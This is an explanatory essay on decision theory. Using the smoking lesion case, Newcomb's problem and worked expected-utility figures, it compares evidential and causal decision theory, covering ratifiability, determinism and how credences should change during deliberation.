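# Deciding when your choice is correlated with an outcome it does not cause

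## The smoking case and the terms needed to discuss it

The smoking lesion case is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that both causes cancer and inclines them to smoke. Cancer is therefore far more common among smokers than among non-smokers, even though smoking does not cause it. The question is whether you should smoke in this world if you would enjoy it and do not know whether you have the lesion.

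The obvious answer is that you should smoke. Smoking does not affect whether you have the lesion, so you would give up a pleasure for nothing by abstaining. The case for abstaining is that nearly everyone who smokes in this world has the lesion, so if you learned that you were going to take up smoking, you would have good reason to be frightened. People who give these two answers can agree on every fact about lesions and cancer. They disagree about whether a correlation between an act and an outcome should count in deciding what to do when the act does not cause the outcome.

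The smoking case comes from a suggestion by the statistician R. A. Fisher, in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), that a person's genes might influence both smoking and lung cancer, making the two correlated without either causing the other. Smoking does cause lung cancer, and the World Health Organization names it as the primary risk factor in the fact sheet *Lung cancer* (2026).

### Correlation, common cause and screening off

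The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is P(A & B) / P(A), the probability that both hold divided by the probability that A holds, provided P(A) is not zero. In decision theory these probabilities are usually credences, a person's degrees of belief, rather than objective chances. Two variables are correlated when learning the value of one changes the probability of the other. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Decision* defines positive correlation as P(A & B) > P(A) × P(B). Dividing both sides by P(A) gives P(B | A) > P(B). The relation is symmetrical. If learning that someone smokes doubles the probability that they have cancer, then learning that they have cancer doubles the probability that they smoke. So correlation alone does not show which of the two is the cause, or whether either is.

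The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simple example of correlation without influence. You toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads. Heads on the next toss is now more probable, though the first toss does not affect the second. The coin's bias is their common cause, an earlier factor that influences both results and so correlates them. If you then find out the exact bias, you can learn nothing more about the second toss from the first, which is what it means for the bias to screen off one toss from the other.

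A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The graph of the smoking case has three nodes and two arrows:

smoking ← lesion → cancer

The causal graph has no arrow between smoking and cancer, and the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. Once you know whether a person has the lesion, learning whether they smoke doesn't change your estimate of their cancer risk. In symbols, P(cancer | smoking & lesion) = P(cancer | lesion), and the same holds for people without the lesion.

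Smoking and cancer can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Jeffrey works through Fisher's hypothesis on the assumption that 30% of people carry a bad variant of some gene. Of the carriers, 90% smoke and 20% get cancer. Of everyone else, 50% smoke and 1% get cancer. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers have the same risk of cancer. In a population of 10,000, the 3,000 carriers include 2,700 smokers, of whom 540 get cancer. The other 7,000 people include 3,500 smokers, of whom 35 get cancer. In total, 575 of the 6,200 smokers get cancer, or 9.3%, compared with 95 of the 3,800 non-smokers, or 2.5%. Smokers have a higher cancer rate only because carriers make up 44% of smokers and 8% of non-smokers.

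Fisher thought that smoking and lung cancer might really have a common cause of this kind, and he looked for evidence in twins. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) he reported that 24% of identical pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, against 51% of fraternal pairs, and concluded that genes have a considerable influence on smoking. This is evidence for the graph's arrow from genes to smoking, but it does not establish that the same genes cause lung cancer or rule out a further arrow from smoking to cancer. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, the hypothesis was rejected in the 1950s because lung cancer had increased within a few decades, too fast for a change in a population's genes. (Fisher had already conceded that genes would not explain the increase.) A study of identical twins who differed in smoking came only in 1996, and it found more lung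 cancer in the twins who smoked.

### The assumed figures

The smoking lesion case keeps Fisher's graph and stipulates that it is correct. The figures are invented, and much starker than Jeffrey's.

| | People with the lesion | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Share who smoke | 95% | 5% |
| Share who get cancer, whether or not they smoke | 90% | 1% |

Utilities, numbers that measure how much you value each outcome, start from a baseline of 150. Smoking adds 10 and cancer takes away 100.

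| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 160 | 60 |
| Do not smoke | 150 | 50 |

Smoking is therefore worth 10 to you whether or not you get cancer, and avoiding cancer is worth 100. The baseline doesn't affect the choice because it is the same in every outcome. We also assume that your credences match the population figures, so before you deliberate, you think there is a 50% chance that you have the lesion.

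### Two formulas for expected utility

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These weights have to depend on the act in some way. A student who overlooks this might reason that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in both cases she will have had more fun if she does not study, and that she should therefore not study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities to the outcomes in this example. Passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

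Studying both causes success and indicates it, so the example leaves open which of the two relations the weights should follow. Evidential decision theory is the view that you should choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome, using probabilities conditional on the act. Jeffrey proposed it in the book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act whose expected effects are best, ignoring what the act merely indicates. Let K range over the possible states of everything relevant that you cannot influence. The value of an act A is then:

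Evidential: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A & K)

Causal: U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

Σ means that you add up the products for every K. V(A & K) is the expected utility of doing A when K holds. For example, if A is smoking and K is having the lesion, V(A & K) is 0.9 times the utility of smoking and getting cancer plus 0.1 times the utility of smoking and staying well.

The formulas differ only in that the evidential one uses P(K | A) where the causal one uses P(K). In the smoking case, K has two values, lesion and no lesion. With the evidential formula, you evaluate smoking using the probability that you have the lesion given that you smoke, and abstaining using the probability that you have it given that you abstain. With the causal formula, you use one half for both. This difference is enough to make abstaining score higher on the evidential formula and smoking score higher on the causal one.

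The causal formula has several versions. Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), a paper that first appeared in 1978, start from the thought that a person weighing an act should ask what would happen if they performed it. Their weights are credences in conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, S would come about", where S is a state of the world:

U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, S would come about) × u(A & S)

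Here u is the utility of the outcome. Since smoking has no effect on cancer, your credence that you would get cancer if you smoked equals your credence that you will get cancer. The version with K comes from Brian Skyrms, in 1980, and David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1988), which dates from 1981. Skyrms takes each K to be a full specification of the relevant factors outside your influence, while Lewis takes it to be a full account of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do.

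Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* when these versions disagree. Suppose someone offers you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then you should give no credence to "I would lose $99" and none to "I would lose $100". Gibbard and Harper's sum is therefore zero, so a terrible bet counts as acceptable. Lewis and Skyrms avoid this problem because their K need only fix the chances of each outcome. Gallow proves that the formulas agree when there is always a fact about what each act would lead to, given some modest assumptions about how to describe the outcomes. They also agree about smoking in the lesion case.

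In an early defence of the evidential rule, quoted in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Jeffrey argued that preferring something as an act is the same as preferring it as a news item, "for you make the news". Lewis objected that the rule recommends "managing the news", or arranging to receive good news about matters you can't control. Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, calls an act auspicious if it is a sign of good results and efficacious if it helps to produce them. In the lesion case, abstaining from smoking is auspicious, but smoking is efficacious. The evidential formula is simpler because it needs only probabilities and utilities. The causal formula also requires a judgement about what influences what, and philosophers have no agreed account of causal influence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that causal decision theorists must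 accept the awkward result that a rational person will sometimes reject the act they would prefer to learn they had performed.

### Newcomb's problem

The dispute between the two theories grew out of a different puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You see an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take the closed box alone, or both boxes. Yesterday a reliable predictor studied you and forecast your choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left the closed box empty if it forecast that you would take both.

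| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that you care only about the money, that each dollar is worth as much to you as the last, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice people make. By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Taking one box is worth more by this formula at any accuracy above 50.05%, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

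The causal formula instead recommends taking both boxes. Let q be your credence that the million is in the closed box. Your choice cannot change what the predictor did yesterday, so q is the same for both options. One box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and two boxes are worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever q is. The table shows the same difference in each column, with $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 if the money is there and $1,000 against nothing if it is not. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has looked inside the closed box and can signal which choice would leave you richer. She will signal "both" whether or not she saw the million, so you know her advice before she gives it.

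The student who decided not to study also reasoned column by column, and she was wrong. Causal decision theorists say she overlooked that studying affects the result. Taking the second box does not affect what is in the first, so they see no such mistake in taking both. Evidential decision theorists say she overlooked that she is more likely to pass given that she studies. In their view, a person who takes both boxes makes the same mistake, because the first box is more likely to be empty given that they take both. Those who favour taking one box also point out that people who did so mostly left with a million, while people who took both mostly left with a thousand. The usual reply is that business-class passengers are also richer than other passengers, but not because they fly business class.

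Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the smoking case if the predictor works from some earlier state of your brain. That state influences both your choice and, through the prediction, the contents of the box, just as the lesion influences both smoking and cancer. Taking both boxes then corresponds to smoking, since each brings a small, sure gain but is evidence of a bad outcome. In the online discussion *The Smoking Lesion*, one reader concluded from this parallel that you should take one box and not smoke. Another found it much more obvious that you should smoke, and said that a true parallel would be a reason to take both boxes.

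## Two calculations from the same figures

In a population of 20,000, the assumed figures for the lesion, smoking and cancer give these numbers:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People with the lesion | 9,500 | 500 |
| Cancers among them | 8,550 | 450 |
| People without the lesion | 500 | 9,500 |
| Cancers among them | 5 | 95 |
| All cancers | 8,555 of 10,000 | 545 of 10,000 |

The cancer rate is therefore 85.55% among smokers, 5.45% among non-smokers, and 45.5% in the whole population. The evidential formula uses the rate among people who make each choice:

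V(smoke) = 160 − 100 × 0.8555 = 74.45

V(abstain) = 150 − 100 × 0.0545 = 144.55

The causal formula keeps your probability of having the lesion at one half whatever you do, so the risk of cancer is 45.5% for both acts:

U(smoke) = 160 − 100 × 0.455 = 114.5

U(abstain) = 150 − 100 × 0.455 = 104.5

Abstaining comes out 70.1 ahead on the evidential formula, and smoking comes out 10 ahead on the causal one.

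### Matching the averages

An evidentialist, meaning a supporter of evidential decision theory, can argue that the causal values are bad forecasts. If nothing sets you apart from the rest of the population, your expected utility from smoking should equal the smokers' average, which is 74.45. The causal value is 40.05 too high for smokers and 40.05 too low for non-smokers. Averaging over many people in either group would not remove these errors, so the forecasts are biased. The evidentialist blames the single rate of 45.5%, which would be correct for both groups only if the lesion were equally common in each. The case stipulates that it is not. Anyone who uses one rate for both acts is implicitly treating their own choice as an exception, as if choosing broke the correlation the way turning over one of two matched coins does.

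Causalists, who support causal decision theory, can accept these averages and deny that they measure what smoking is worth. The lesion is present in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, so the averages compare two groups who were in very different positions before anyone chose. Comparing people with the same lesion status gives a different result:

| Average utility | With the lesion | Without the lesion |
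|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 70 | 159 |
| Abstain | 60 | 149 |

Smokers do 10 better in each column. They do worse overall only because most of them are in the left column and most non-smokers are in the right one. The causal values are also accurate forecasts of the average utility if everyone made the same choice and their lesions stayed as they were. If all 20,000 people smoked, 9,100 would get cancer and the average utility would be 114.5. If they all abstained, it would be 104.5. So a causalist only has to assume that your lesion status would be the same whether or not you smoked, not that smoking and the lesion are uncorrelated.

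This leads to the dominance argument for smoking. Smoking is better by 10 whether or not you have the lesion, so you should smoke. The case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the same form, and evidentialists and causalists divide over it in the same way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces their dispute to the kind of independence from the acts that the columns of a table must have. Evidentialists require probabilistic independence, and causalists require causal independence. The lesion is causally but not probabilistically independent of smoking.

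### Do the averages show who chose well?

People who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem rely on the same argument from averages. Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that one version of this argument assumes its conclusion. An act's "expected return" is just its evidential value under another name, so the premise that rational people maximise expected return restates evidential decision theory. The same objection applies to requiring your expected utility to match the average for people who choose as you do.

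Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, where the best explanation of one group's doing better is that its members choose more rationally. To test it, he changes Newcomb's problem so that the million is in the closed box if an observer judged yesterday that you have blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who takes only the closed box every month makes about $1 million each time, and a green-eyed man who takes both boxes makes about $1,000. The blue-eyed man is rich because of his eyes, and he leaves $1,000 behind every month. An evidentialist who knew their own eye colour would take both boxes too, since their choice would then be no evidence about the million. Wells concludes that average results are a guide to good choosing only when everyone had the same opportunities. The opportunities differed in the smoking case, where 95% of smokers had a choice between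 70 and 60 and 95% of non-smokers had a choice between 159 and 149.

A character in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* reaches a related conclusion, that the sign of rational choice is the wealth people create rather than the wealth they end up with. By that measure, each smoker in the lesion case creates 10 and each non-smoker creates nothing.

This reply protects the causal position but gives evidentialists little reason to change their view. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis defends taking both boxes by arguing that people who did so never had a million to take, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. Yet Lewis admits that the dispute is a standoff. If you expect a large enough reward to accompany one choice and not the other, that expectation makes the choice rational by the evidential standard. So evidentialists can never foresee that the choice they consider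 rational will leave them poorer than the alternative, and they can consistently refuse to excuse causalists who do foresee this about their own choice.

Evidentialists do run into trouble if they treat average results as a general test of decision theories. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which they do badly. A fair coin lands where only you can see it. You announce "up" or "down", and a demon who has already predicted your plan then guesses how the coin fell. After heads, every theory recommends "up". After tails, an evidentialist says "down", because a correctly predicted "down" pays 44 and a correctly predicted "up" pays 34 on average. But with this plan the announcement reveals how the coin fell, and the evidentialist averages 42 over the whole game. A follower of one version of causal decision theory says "up" whichever way the coin lands, so the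 demon has to guess at random and the average is 127.

Most of that advantage comes from a prize of 400 for saying "up" after heads when the demon guesses wrong. If the prize were below 60, the evidentialist would have the better average, even though the two players disagree only about what to do after tails, where the prize is irrelevant. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use average results to argue for their theory. His argument rules out the general principle that the better theory is the one whose followers do better. It doesn't settle which probabilities you should use when deciding whether to smoke.

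Intuition may not settle it either. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) presents two absurd professors in a short play. The first keeps touching electrical outlets that scan the brains of people who approach. If an outlet predicts a touch, it gives a shock to anyone who touches it and a slightly worse shock to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant melody when touched and otherwise does nothing. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet makes, but the professor gets a shock every time while everyone else walks past unharmed.

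The second professor wants to give a visitor a painful shock for her own good. Last week, a device predicted whether the professor would do this, and gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that the professor would not. A shock today would be a sign that the visitor had avoided those twenty. When the visitor tries to say what happened last week, the professor refuses to listen, because either answer would make today's shock pointless.

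Both professors seem irrational, but their situations have the same structure, and hardly any decision theorist holds a view that implies both are irrational. Elga suspects that the way at least one of the cases is presented misleads us, and thinks each side must explain why the opposing intuition is tempting. Presentation may also affect our intuition about smoking. The choice to smoke may seem obvious partly because we picture someone giving up a harmless pleasure and pay less attention to the 8,555 smokers with cancer.

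### What the risk of cancer refers to

A causalist might object that your actual risk is either 90% or 1%, and that 45.5% is only your estimate because you don't know which. To see how changing a risk differs from changing an estimate, imagine a surgeon who can remove the lesion and leave the patient as healthy as someone who never had it. Before the operation, she estimates the patient's risk of cancer at 45.5%. She then finds the lesion and raises her estimate to 90%, though the patient is in no more danger than before. When she removes the lesion, the risk itself falls to 1%. Someone whose estimate rises from 45.5% to 85.55% on deciding to smoke is like a surgeon who has probably found a lesion but cannot remove it.

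An evidentialist can reply that the 90% figure is no more real than the others. It is the cancer rate among people with the lesion, just as 85.55% is the rate among smokers. If further facts about the body settle which people with the lesion get cancer, someone who knew those facts would replace 90% with 0% or 100%. On this view, a probability is a reasonable estimate based on what you know, and you have to choose without knowing whether you have the lesion. Your expected utility is 109.5 before you decide, 74.45 if you decide to smoke, and 144.55 if you decide to abstain. These are real expectations, and it would be contradictory to say that your expected utility had risen but you did not expect to do better.

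The evidentialist is right that causalists shouldn't base their argument on one probability being more real than another. They don't need to, because the surgeon example also works with credences. Before she operates, the surgeon is 45.5% confident that the patient would get cancer if she left him alone, and 1% confident that he would if she removed any lesion she found. You are 45.5% confident that you would get cancer if you smoked, and equally confident that you would if you abstained. Gibbard and Harper's version of the causal formula uses credences of this kind. The disagreement is therefore about whether to weight outcomes by these credences or by conditional probabilities, both of which are estimates made by someone who doesn't know all the facts.

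*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the causal side by asking why you would make your life worse to suppress evidence of cancer if you care about whether you get it rather than whether you know about it. Evidentialists would answer that their estimate is also about getting cancer. Someone who abstains can reasonably expect to stay well, unlike someone who smokes.

### How strong the correlation has to be

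The evidential advice depends on how closely smoking matches the lesion. Let m be the share of people with the lesion who smoke, and suppose that the same share of people without it abstain. In the original figures, m is 95%. Since half the population has the lesion, m is also the probability that a smoker has it, and 1 − m is the probability that a non-smoker has it. Using the average utilities for each group:

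V(smoke) = 70m + 159(1 − m) = 159 − 89m

V(abstain) = 60(1 − m) + 149m = 60 + 89m

Abstaining has the higher value when 60 + 89m > 159 − 89m, that is, when m is greater than 99/178, or about 55.6%. At that value of m, 50.5% of smokers and 40.5% of non-smokers get cancer. Avoiding cancer is worth 100, so a gap of ten percentage points is worth 10, the same as the pleasure of smoking.

If the correlation is weak enough, evidential reasoning also favours smoking. In Jeffrey's figures for Fisher's hypothesis, the cancer rates are 9.3% for smokers and 2.5% for non-smokers, a gap of only 6.8 points. With the utilities used here, an evidentialist who accepted those rates would smoke. The causal values do not depend on m, so the value of smoking stays 10 higher than that of not smoking, however strong the correlation.

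### Perfect correlation and determinism

Suppose now that everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and that nobody else smokes or gets cancer. The evidential value of smoking is then 60 and that of abstaining is 150. Smoking still has the higher causal value, at 110 compared with 100 for abstaining.

The evidentialist can argue further from determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A man who works to support himself becomes convinced that determinism is true. Whether he will starve is already settled, so his objective chance of starving is either 0% or 100%, and nothing he does will change it. Most people would still expect him to go to work. He thinks he will probably starve if he quits and probably survive if he doesn't, and he acts on those estimates. If he is right to do so, the evidentialist concludes, you can also act on the estimate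 that you will stay well if you abstain, even though you can't change whether you have the lesion.

The argument works against the view that only changes in objective chance should matter to a decision, but not against the causal formula, which already uses credences. Even in a deterministic world, the man gets paid because he works, and he would not get paid if he stayed at home. Abstaining from smoking, by contrast, does not remove a lesion in any world. A worker who quit because his fate was settled would be making the same mistake as the student who decided not to study. Causalists can therefore explain why the man should go to work without conceding that you should abstain.

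Perfect correlation raises a harder problem for causal decision theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard view that a perfectly accurate predictor makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because a person who takes one box would still have done better by taking both. Likewise, in the deterministic smoking case, a non-smoker would supposedly have had 160 instead of 150 by smoking. But if the laws of nature prevent people without the lesion from smoking, nobody can get 160 without breaking those laws. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that you cannot hold both the past and deterministic laws fixed while varying your choice. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (2024), notes that this difficulty produces counterexamples to the version of causal decision theory that asks what would happen if you chose differently.

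In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) describe a bet offered to Simone. If she accepts, she wins a car worth $10,000 if a certain claim about the past is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that the claim is true, but she also knows that if it is true, the laws of nature guarantee that she will not bet. Under the causal formula, the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, even though she will lose $10 if she bets.

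Their remedy is to give no weight to an outcome that you are certain would violate the laws. Believing in determinism doesn't by itself rule out any outcome, since you usually don't know which acts the past has excluded. So their theory agrees with ordinary causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem and about the original smoking case, where 500 people smoke without having the lesion. But if you knew that the laws tied smoking to the lesion without exception, only two outcomes would remain, smoking with cancer (worth 60) and abstaining without cancer (worth 150), and the theory would recommend abstaining.

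An evidentialist can object that this makes the advice change abruptly. Under the theory, you should smoke when the correlation is 99.9% but abstain when the laws make it perfect, even though smokers' prospects are almost the same in both cases. The causalist can answer that at 99.9% a few people without the lesion smoke and are 10 better off for it, and you might be one of them.

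## The two rows of coins: when does acting remove a correlation?

Evidentialists who accuse causalists of treating their own choice as an exception sometimes explain the mistake with coins. Someone lays out two rows of coins so that each coin in the front row shows the same face as its partner in the back row. If you look at one coin, you know what its partner shows. But if you turn over a coin in the front row, its partner doesn't change, so the two no longer match. On this account, a causalist thinks of their own choice as if it were turning over one coin after the rows are laid out.

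The evidentialist replies that the hand disturbs a match that already existed. In the lesion case, the correlation is between the lesion and the choice itself. Your place in the front row is empty until you choose, so there is no match to disturb. Choosing puts a coin there, and the evidentialist concludes that choosing cannot remove the correlation.

### Three ways to set a coin

Whether this is right depends on how you choose heads or tails for each coin in the front row. Suppose a clerk tosses a fair coin 100 times, writes down the results, and lays out the back row from that list. You then fill the front row in one of three ways.

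In the first case, you toss a fresh coin for each place. You should expect about 50 matches. The correlation is zero, so seeing a coin in the front row doesn't help you predict its partner.

In the second case, you copy the back row and then turn over every coin in your own. Heads in front now always means tails behind, so the correlation is as strong as before but reversed. If you instead turn each coin with probability t, the correlation is 1 − 2t on the usual scale from −1 to 1, so removing it this way requires a probability of one half.

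In the third case, you set each coin by following your own copy of the clerk's list. Every pair matches, although you placed the whole front row by hand and neither row affects the other. If you misread five lines, 95 of the 100 pairs match, just as 95% of people in the assumed figures make the choice that goes with their lesion status.

The lesion case resembles the third set-up, with the list corresponding to the lesion, the back row to cancer and the front row to smoking. If you had put down tails instead of heads, the coin behind would still have shown heads, which is the causalist's point about cancer. The evidentialist is also right that if you learn you put down heads, you should expect heads behind. The analogy refutes only someone who reasons that the correlation must be gone because the coin behind stays the same, and a causalist does not have to reason that way.

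You could try to put yourself in the first set-up by tossing a coin to decide whether to smoke. Joyce (2009) notes in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that if the toss is independent of the lesion, an act that follows from the toss is no evidence about the lesion. Your estimated risk of cancer would then be 45.5% whether or not you smoked. But Joyce adds that people can often go back on such a plan. Suppose that a fifth of people ignore the coin and do what they would have done without it. When the coin lands on "smoke", 99% of people with the lesion smoke, and so do 81% of those without it. Of those who refuse, 95% are free of the lesion, compared with 45% of those who obey. An evidentialist who can still refuse therefore has a reason to, so the toss removes the correlation only for someone who is bound to obey it.

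### The desire, the decision and the act

"Smoking" could refer to any of three events in the lesion case. Suppose you feel a desire to smoke at one o'clock, decide to smoke at two, and light a cigarette at three. The advice depends on which of these the lesion influences directly.

Suppose the lesion affects your choice only by producing the desire to smoke, which 95% of people with the lesion feel and 5% of people without it feel. When you notice the desire at one o'clock, your estimated risk of cancer rises to 85.55%, and nothing you decide at two will change it. Smoking is then worth 74.45 and abstaining 64.45, so an evidentialist would smoke too, treating the desire like a craving or a medical test.

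The assumed figures fit this reading badly. Smoking adds 10 for everyone, which suggests that everyone wants to smoke equally strongly. A critic may then ask why some people decide to smoke and others don't. The evidentialist can answer that the lesion influences how people reason. People with it tend to be convinced by the thought that smoking cannot give them a lesion, and people without it tend to be put off by the statistics. The weakness of this answer is that someone who notices which argument convinces her has learned something about her lesion before she decides.

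If the lesion influences the decision, the news comes at two o'clock, and it is just as bad for someone who decides to smoke and then finds that there are no cigarettes. She probably has the lesion, and she has also missed the pleasure of smoking. The same kind of accident can happen in Newcomb's problem. Someone who decides to take one box but absent-mindedly picks up both will probably leave with $1,001,000, while someone who decides to take both but drops the open one will probably leave with nothing.

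Assuming that such accidents have nothing to do with the lesion, these are the expected utilities:

| | Smokes at three | Does not smoke at three |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to smoke at two | 74.45 | 64.45 |
| Decides not to smoke at two | 154.55 | 144.55 |

Smoking adds 10 to the expectation in each row. The decision to smoke lowers it by 80.1 in each column, because it raises the estimated risk of cancer from 5.45% to 85.55%. The evidential formula combines these two amounts, so abstaining leads by 70.1.

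Jeffrey once used the distinction between decision and act to make evidential decision theory recommend smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a decision ratifiable if the act it selects has the highest expected utility given the probabilities you would have after making that decision. A decision to smoke is ratifiable and a decision to abstain is not, because smoking has the higher expected utility after either decision (74.45 against 64.45 if you have decided to smoke, and 154.55 against 144.55 if you have decided to abstain).

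An evidentialist can object that nobody can obtain 154.55 on purpose. If you decide not to smoke and then smoke deliberately, you have changed your decision, which moves you to the top row. Jeffrey later acknowledged that the test fails in some cases. The encyclopedia also reports Joyce's argument that the reasons for caring about ratifiability are causal, so the resulting theory is not purely evidential even where the test gives the right advice.

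The third possibility is that the lesion works after the decision, by making people smoke regardless of what they decided. Your decision at two would then be no evidence about the lesion. If you decided to smoke and found the shop shut, your estimated risk of cancer would still be 45.5%. You would learn something about the lesion only at three, when you had nothing left to decide. Jeffrey finds something like this believable for real smokers who have "quit" many times and know the cycle of temptation, resolution and betrayal. He thinks quitting and continuing are not really options for such a person.

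According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Ellery Eells held that a choice is genuine only if the decision screens off the act from the state of the world. This condition separates the last two possibilities. The table meets it, because the risk of cancer is the same across each row, but a lesion that overrides people's decisions does not. Even where the decision screens off the act, the decision is correlated with the lesion, so the dispute moves from three o'clock to two o'clock.

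There is a good reason to prefer the earlier time. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) points out that you can't be quite sure your muscles still work. If raising your arms were an option in the strict sense, it would carry the good news that you are not paralysed, and both evidential and causal formulas would count this in its favour. Yet wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise your arms. This suggests that your options are to decide or to try, and that succeeding is not part of the option. Schwarz thinks decisions are not entirely secure either, because you might be unsure what you have decided, or something might stop you from deciding. He concludes that none of the usual descriptions of acts or decisions captures exactly what an agent chooses between.

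### Learning and doing

A causalist can object that the word "choice" covers both learning something and doing something. If you decide to smoke while stranded on an island with nothing to smoke, you learn that you probably have the lesion, but you do nothing that could affect your health. When you later light a cigarette on the mainland, you gain pleasure without changing your risk of cancer. On this view, the puzzle comes from treating the bad news as a result of the act.

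The distinction has a formal counterpart in Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, which pairs evidential decision theory with learning and causal decision theory with bringing something about. Learning that you own a Rolex should make you more confident that you are rich, because mostly rich people own them, but buying one makes you poorer. You revise your credences by conditional probability when you learn something, and by a procedure called imaging when you bring it about. Imaging shifts probability only according to what the act would cause. If you are certain that an act has no effect on a state, imaging leaves the probability of that state unchanged, so your credence that you have the lesion stays at one half.

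The evidentialist answers that you can't learn your decision before you make it. A friend who says she hasn't yet chosen between China and Mexico, but already knows she will go to China, has in fact chosen. A chess program can't find out which move it will select before selecting it. Likewise, you find out that you plan to smoke only by forming the plan, whereas you can notice a desire while the decision is still open.

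Causalists may say that this exaggerates how little people know in advance. Most of us can predict many of our decisions fairly well, and some people know from experience that they will give in. The evidentialist can accept that, before two o'clock, such predictions would shift your credence that you have the lesion. The decision would then supply the remaining information. If you could predict the decision perfectly, you would already have all the information it could give you and should smoke, as in the case of the desire.

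The philosopher Isaac Levi held the stricter view that while you are deliberating, you have no degrees of belief about which act you will perform. The encyclopedia summarises this as the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. If he was right, you can't use the evidential formula, because you can't calculate P(lesion | smoke) without a value for P(smoke), though you can still use the causal formula. Joyce replied that a deliberating person can sensibly have such degrees of belief, even though we can't measure them in the usual way by offering bets, since a bet on your own act may change what you do.

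*Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) takes the reply further. It argues that your beliefs about what you are about to do are so closely tied to the causes of your doing it that you can create evidence about your act, and that this evidence can outweigh earlier correlations. If 95% of people like you have always smoked, but you have just firmly decided not to, you can reasonably expect not to smoke. This explains how you can be confident of an act that your history made unlikely, but the decision could still be evidence about your history. An evidentialist would say that a firm decision not to smoke is excellent evidence that you lack the lesion.

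The evidentialist is right that learning and deciding can happen together. This shows that you can't use the news as you would use a medical test, but it doesn't settle whether the news is a reason to decide one way rather than another.

### Which probabilities change when you decide?

Before you deliberate, your credence that you will smoke is 0.5. If you settle on smoking, it rises to 1. Your other credences have to fit with this, since

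P(cancer) = P(cancer | smoke) × P(smoke) + P(cancer | abstain) × P(abstain)

P(cancer) starts at 0.8555 × 0.5 + 0.0545 × 0.5 = 0.455. When P(smoke) reaches 1, the second product disappears and P(cancer) must equal P(cancer | smoke), so the two can't stay at 0.455 and 0.8555. If you keep the conditional probabilities fixed, P(cancer) rises by 0.801 for each unit of P(smoke), passing 0.655 when you are 75% sure that you will smoke and ending at 0.8555. If you instead keep P(cancer) at 0.455, P(cancer | smoke) has to fall to 0.455.

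Jeffrey calls a conditional probability rigid if it stays constant while the probability of its condition changes. He suggests that we can use rigidity to tell causes from effects in a person's thinking. Correlation is symmetrical, but if you treat A as a cause of B, you keep P(B | A) and P(B | not A) fixed as you become more or less confident of A. By this test, someone who keeps P(cancer | smoke) at 0.8555 throughout deliberation treats smoking as if it caused cancer.

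In Fisher's case, Jeffrey instead keeps the probabilities given the gene fixed. Applied to the lesion, this means that P(smoke | lesion) stays at 0.95 and P(smoke | no lesion) at 0.05, while your credence that you have the lesion varies. Your credence that you will smoke can then never go above 0.95, which it reaches only when you are certain that you have the lesion. The three policies compare as follows when you are as sure of smoking as each allows:

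| | Before deciding | Keeping P(cancer given smoking) | Keeping P(cancer) | Keeping P(smoking given lesion status) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(smoking) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| P(lesion) | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |
| P(cancer) | 0.455 | 0.8555 | 0.455 | 0.9 |
| P(cancer given smoking) | 0.8555 | 0.8555 | 0.455 | 0.9 |

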